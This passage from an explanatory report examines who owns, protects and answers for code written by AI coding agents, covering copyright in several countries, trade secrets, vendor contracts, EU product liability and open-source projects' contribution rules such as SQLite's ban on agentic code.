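UK law can protect a work that has no human author. *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 9* (1988) defines the author of a computer-generated literary work, such as a program, as the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this person will usually be whoever entered the prompt. The developer who requested the linter label could therefore be its author in the UK but not in the US.

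Automations are harder to classify. If an alert starts an agent, the party who made the necessary arrangements might be the engineer who wrote the standing instruction, the administrator who set up the machine, or the company. No British court has decided how the section applies to AI output.

The section's basic meaning is also uncertain. It applies only to original works, and courts now define an original work as one that reflects its author's own creative choices, which seems to require a human author. The government thinks a court is unlikely to decide that the section can never apply, but admits that it is unclear what would count as an original work by a machine.

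In March 2026, the government proposed removing this protection while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. It doubts that companies need an incentive to produce works that are so cheap to make, and points out that the US and China attract more AI investment without an equivalent rule. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping the protection. A British company would be unwise to rely on this protection for its most valuable code.

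Chinese law has no special rule for computer-generated works. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court found that a man owned the copyright in an image he had generated with Stable Diffusion. The court relied on his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. The US Copyright Office would probably give the same prompts less weight, treating them as repeated attempts at a random result. The Chinese decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't concern code.

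### What secrecy and contracts still protect

A company can use trade secret law to protect code without copyright. The law generally covers information that is valuable because others don't have it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Trade secret protection works best for code that runs only on the company's own servers. Code for a web page reaches every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Trade secret law also doesn't stop a competitor from independently writing the same thing or working out how a product functions by lawfully studying it. If an agent uploads the repository to a public address, the company may lose the secret permanently, and it would have no copyright in the agent-written parts to rely on instead. An egress policy can prevent the upload, and it is also evidence that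 the company took reasonable steps to protect the secret.

A company can also make customers promise not to copy its code. That promise generally binds only those who agreed to it, so it is of little use against a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

Contracts with AI vendors can settle whether the vendor claims ownership of the output. OpenAI told the UK government that it doesn't claim copyright over what its models generate. This removes a possible rival owner, but no vendor can give a customer a copyright that the law doesn't recognize.

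The lack of copyright may matter less to companies than it first appears. The US Copyright Office found no case for extra protection and noted that AI developers already benefit from patents, trade secrets and being first to market. A company like Stripe earns money by running its software, not by selling copies, so a copied function would rarely threaten its business. Copying is a greater risk for a company that sells programs for customers to install.

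### Who answers for harm

An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money of its own to compensate the people it harms. They have to claim against a company or a person.

The company that deployed the code is usually the most obvious target for a legal claim. A customer who suffers a loss will look first at her contract, in which the company may have promised a level of service regardless of who wrote the code. Someone without a contract generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The details vary between countries, but saying that an agent wrote the code is unlikely to be a defence on its own. A court would probably ask how the company tested the change, who reviewed it and what access the agent had. Accurate approval records would help the company show that it took care.

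Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an injured person would normally sue the company instead of the engineer who approved the code. The engineer could still be disciplined and, in some cases, held personally liable, particularly for deliberate wrongdoing. Making one engineer responsible for hundreds of changes she had no time to read wouldn't make the software safer, and could make the company's procedures look careless.

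The vendor's liability depends on what went wrong. If a flaw in the vendor's isolation lets one customer's agent read another's code, the fault is largely the vendor's. If an agent writes a faulty refund calculation and the customer merges it without tests, the vendor can argue that the customer made the final decision. Cursor, for example, says nothing merges until a person reviews the change. A customer that let an automation approve the change would have a weaker claim against the vendor.

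#### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier for some people to claim compensation for harm from software. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law, so a claimant will rely on a particular country's law. No court can have applied the new rules to an agent's code yet.

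If an agent writes faulty code for a home heater and the heater overheats and burns a tenant, the manufacturer could be liable, just as it could if an engineer had written the code. It couldn't use its terms of sale to escape liability to the tenant. If the software is too complex for the tenant to explain the defect, a court may in some circumstances presume that there was one. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which might include the agent's transcripts.

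If the same kind of mistake made a payments company charge a shop twice, the directive wouldn't compensate the shop, because it doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for business. The shop would have to rely on its contract or another area of law. For much of the software that coding agents now write, contracts will probably matter more than the directive.

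A harder question is whether the heater's manufacturer or the tenant could hold the agent's vendor liable. A coding agent is software, and therefore a product. But one faulty function doesn't necessarily make the agent defective, since users should expect some mistakes and the manufacturer chose to put the function in the heater.

#### What vendor contracts can shift

Two clauses in the contract largely determine how much of a customer's loss the vendor will share. In an indemnity, the vendor promises to cover certain claims that other people bring against the customer. A liability cap limits the total the vendor pays. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for coding agents under a contract that caps liability at one year's fees. If an agent's mistake costs the company $2 million, the company can recover at most $60,000, or 3%, even if the vendor was at fault.

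An indemnity may cover only copyright claims, not losses from an outage. Copyright claims are a real risk because an agent can reproduce someone else's protected code, and the company can infringe that copyright even if it owns none in the agent's output. It isn't always clear who should be liable. Many respondents to the UK consultation wanted both AI developers and users to be liable for infringing output, with developers bearing more of the burden, and some asked the government to clarify the law.

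Customers comparing vendors should check whether editing the code, turning off a filter or combining the output with other software cancels the indemnity. These are normal steps in software development, so an indemnity that excluded all three would cover very little. They should also check whether the contract treats damage from an agent's actions, such as deleting a database, differently from damage caused by the code it writes.

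### Rules of open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code, so they can't protect it by keeping it secret. Most use a licence that relies on copyright and permits copying on conditions such as crediting the authors. If nobody holds copyright in code that an agent wrote, the project may be unable to enforce those conditions for that code.

Projects have responded with different rules for contributors. Contributors to the Linux kernel can use an "Assisted-by" trailer to disclose that they used AI. Meltano, an open-source tool for moving data, welcomes changes made with agents, but its *Agentic Coding* warns that the project will close a pull request without review if the contributor doesn't seem to have personally reviewed, understood and tested it.

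Processing, a programming tool popular with visual artists, is stricter. An unofficial copy of its *AGENTS.md* says the project rejects pull requests generated entirely by AI, and contributors must understand and take responsibility for every change. Meltano could accept a change written entirely by an agent if an engineer had carefully reviewed it, but Processing would not.

SQLite, a widely used database program, "does not accept agentic code", according to the project rule quoted in *sqlite AGENTS.md* (Willison, 2026). The rule used to include the word "(currently)", which the project removed to strengthen the statement. SQLite does accept bug reports from agents if they include a test case that reproduces the problem, and contributors can attach a possible fix as an illustration. For pull requests in general, SQLite's developers may study a concise, well-written proposal and then write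 the change themselves.

Rewriting the change takes more work than merging it, but it lets SQLite use the idea, which copyright doesn't protect, without copying the code. This matters because SQLite is in the public domain, so nobody holds copyright in it and anyone can use it without a licence. An agent's output could contain code that belongs to someone else, which would be a problem for SQLite even if the rest of the output had no copyright.

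SQLite already guards against this risk with human contributors. Its founder, D. Richard Hipp, says the project requires paperwork to confirm that a contribution "does not contaminate the SQLite core with licensed code" (Willison, 2025, *Copyright Release for Contributions To SQLite*). Contributors state that, to the best of their knowledge, they wrote the changes themselves or derived them from certain earlier works. Someone who submits an agent's code can't honestly claim to have written it and may have no way of knowing what the model copied, which probably helps explain the ban.

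Despite the ban, SQLite's developers received so many AI-generated bug reports in May 2026 that they created a separate forum for reports from agents and other automated tools (SQLite, 2026). The reports varied in quality, but Willison notes that Hipp responded with a flurry of code changes, so at least some were useful.

All these rules depend on contributors' honesty, because nobody can reliably recognize an agent's code once someone has removed the marks. If a contributor falsely claimed to have written an agent's code, SQLite's developers would know whom to hold responsible, but they would still have to find and replace any code that belonged to someone else.
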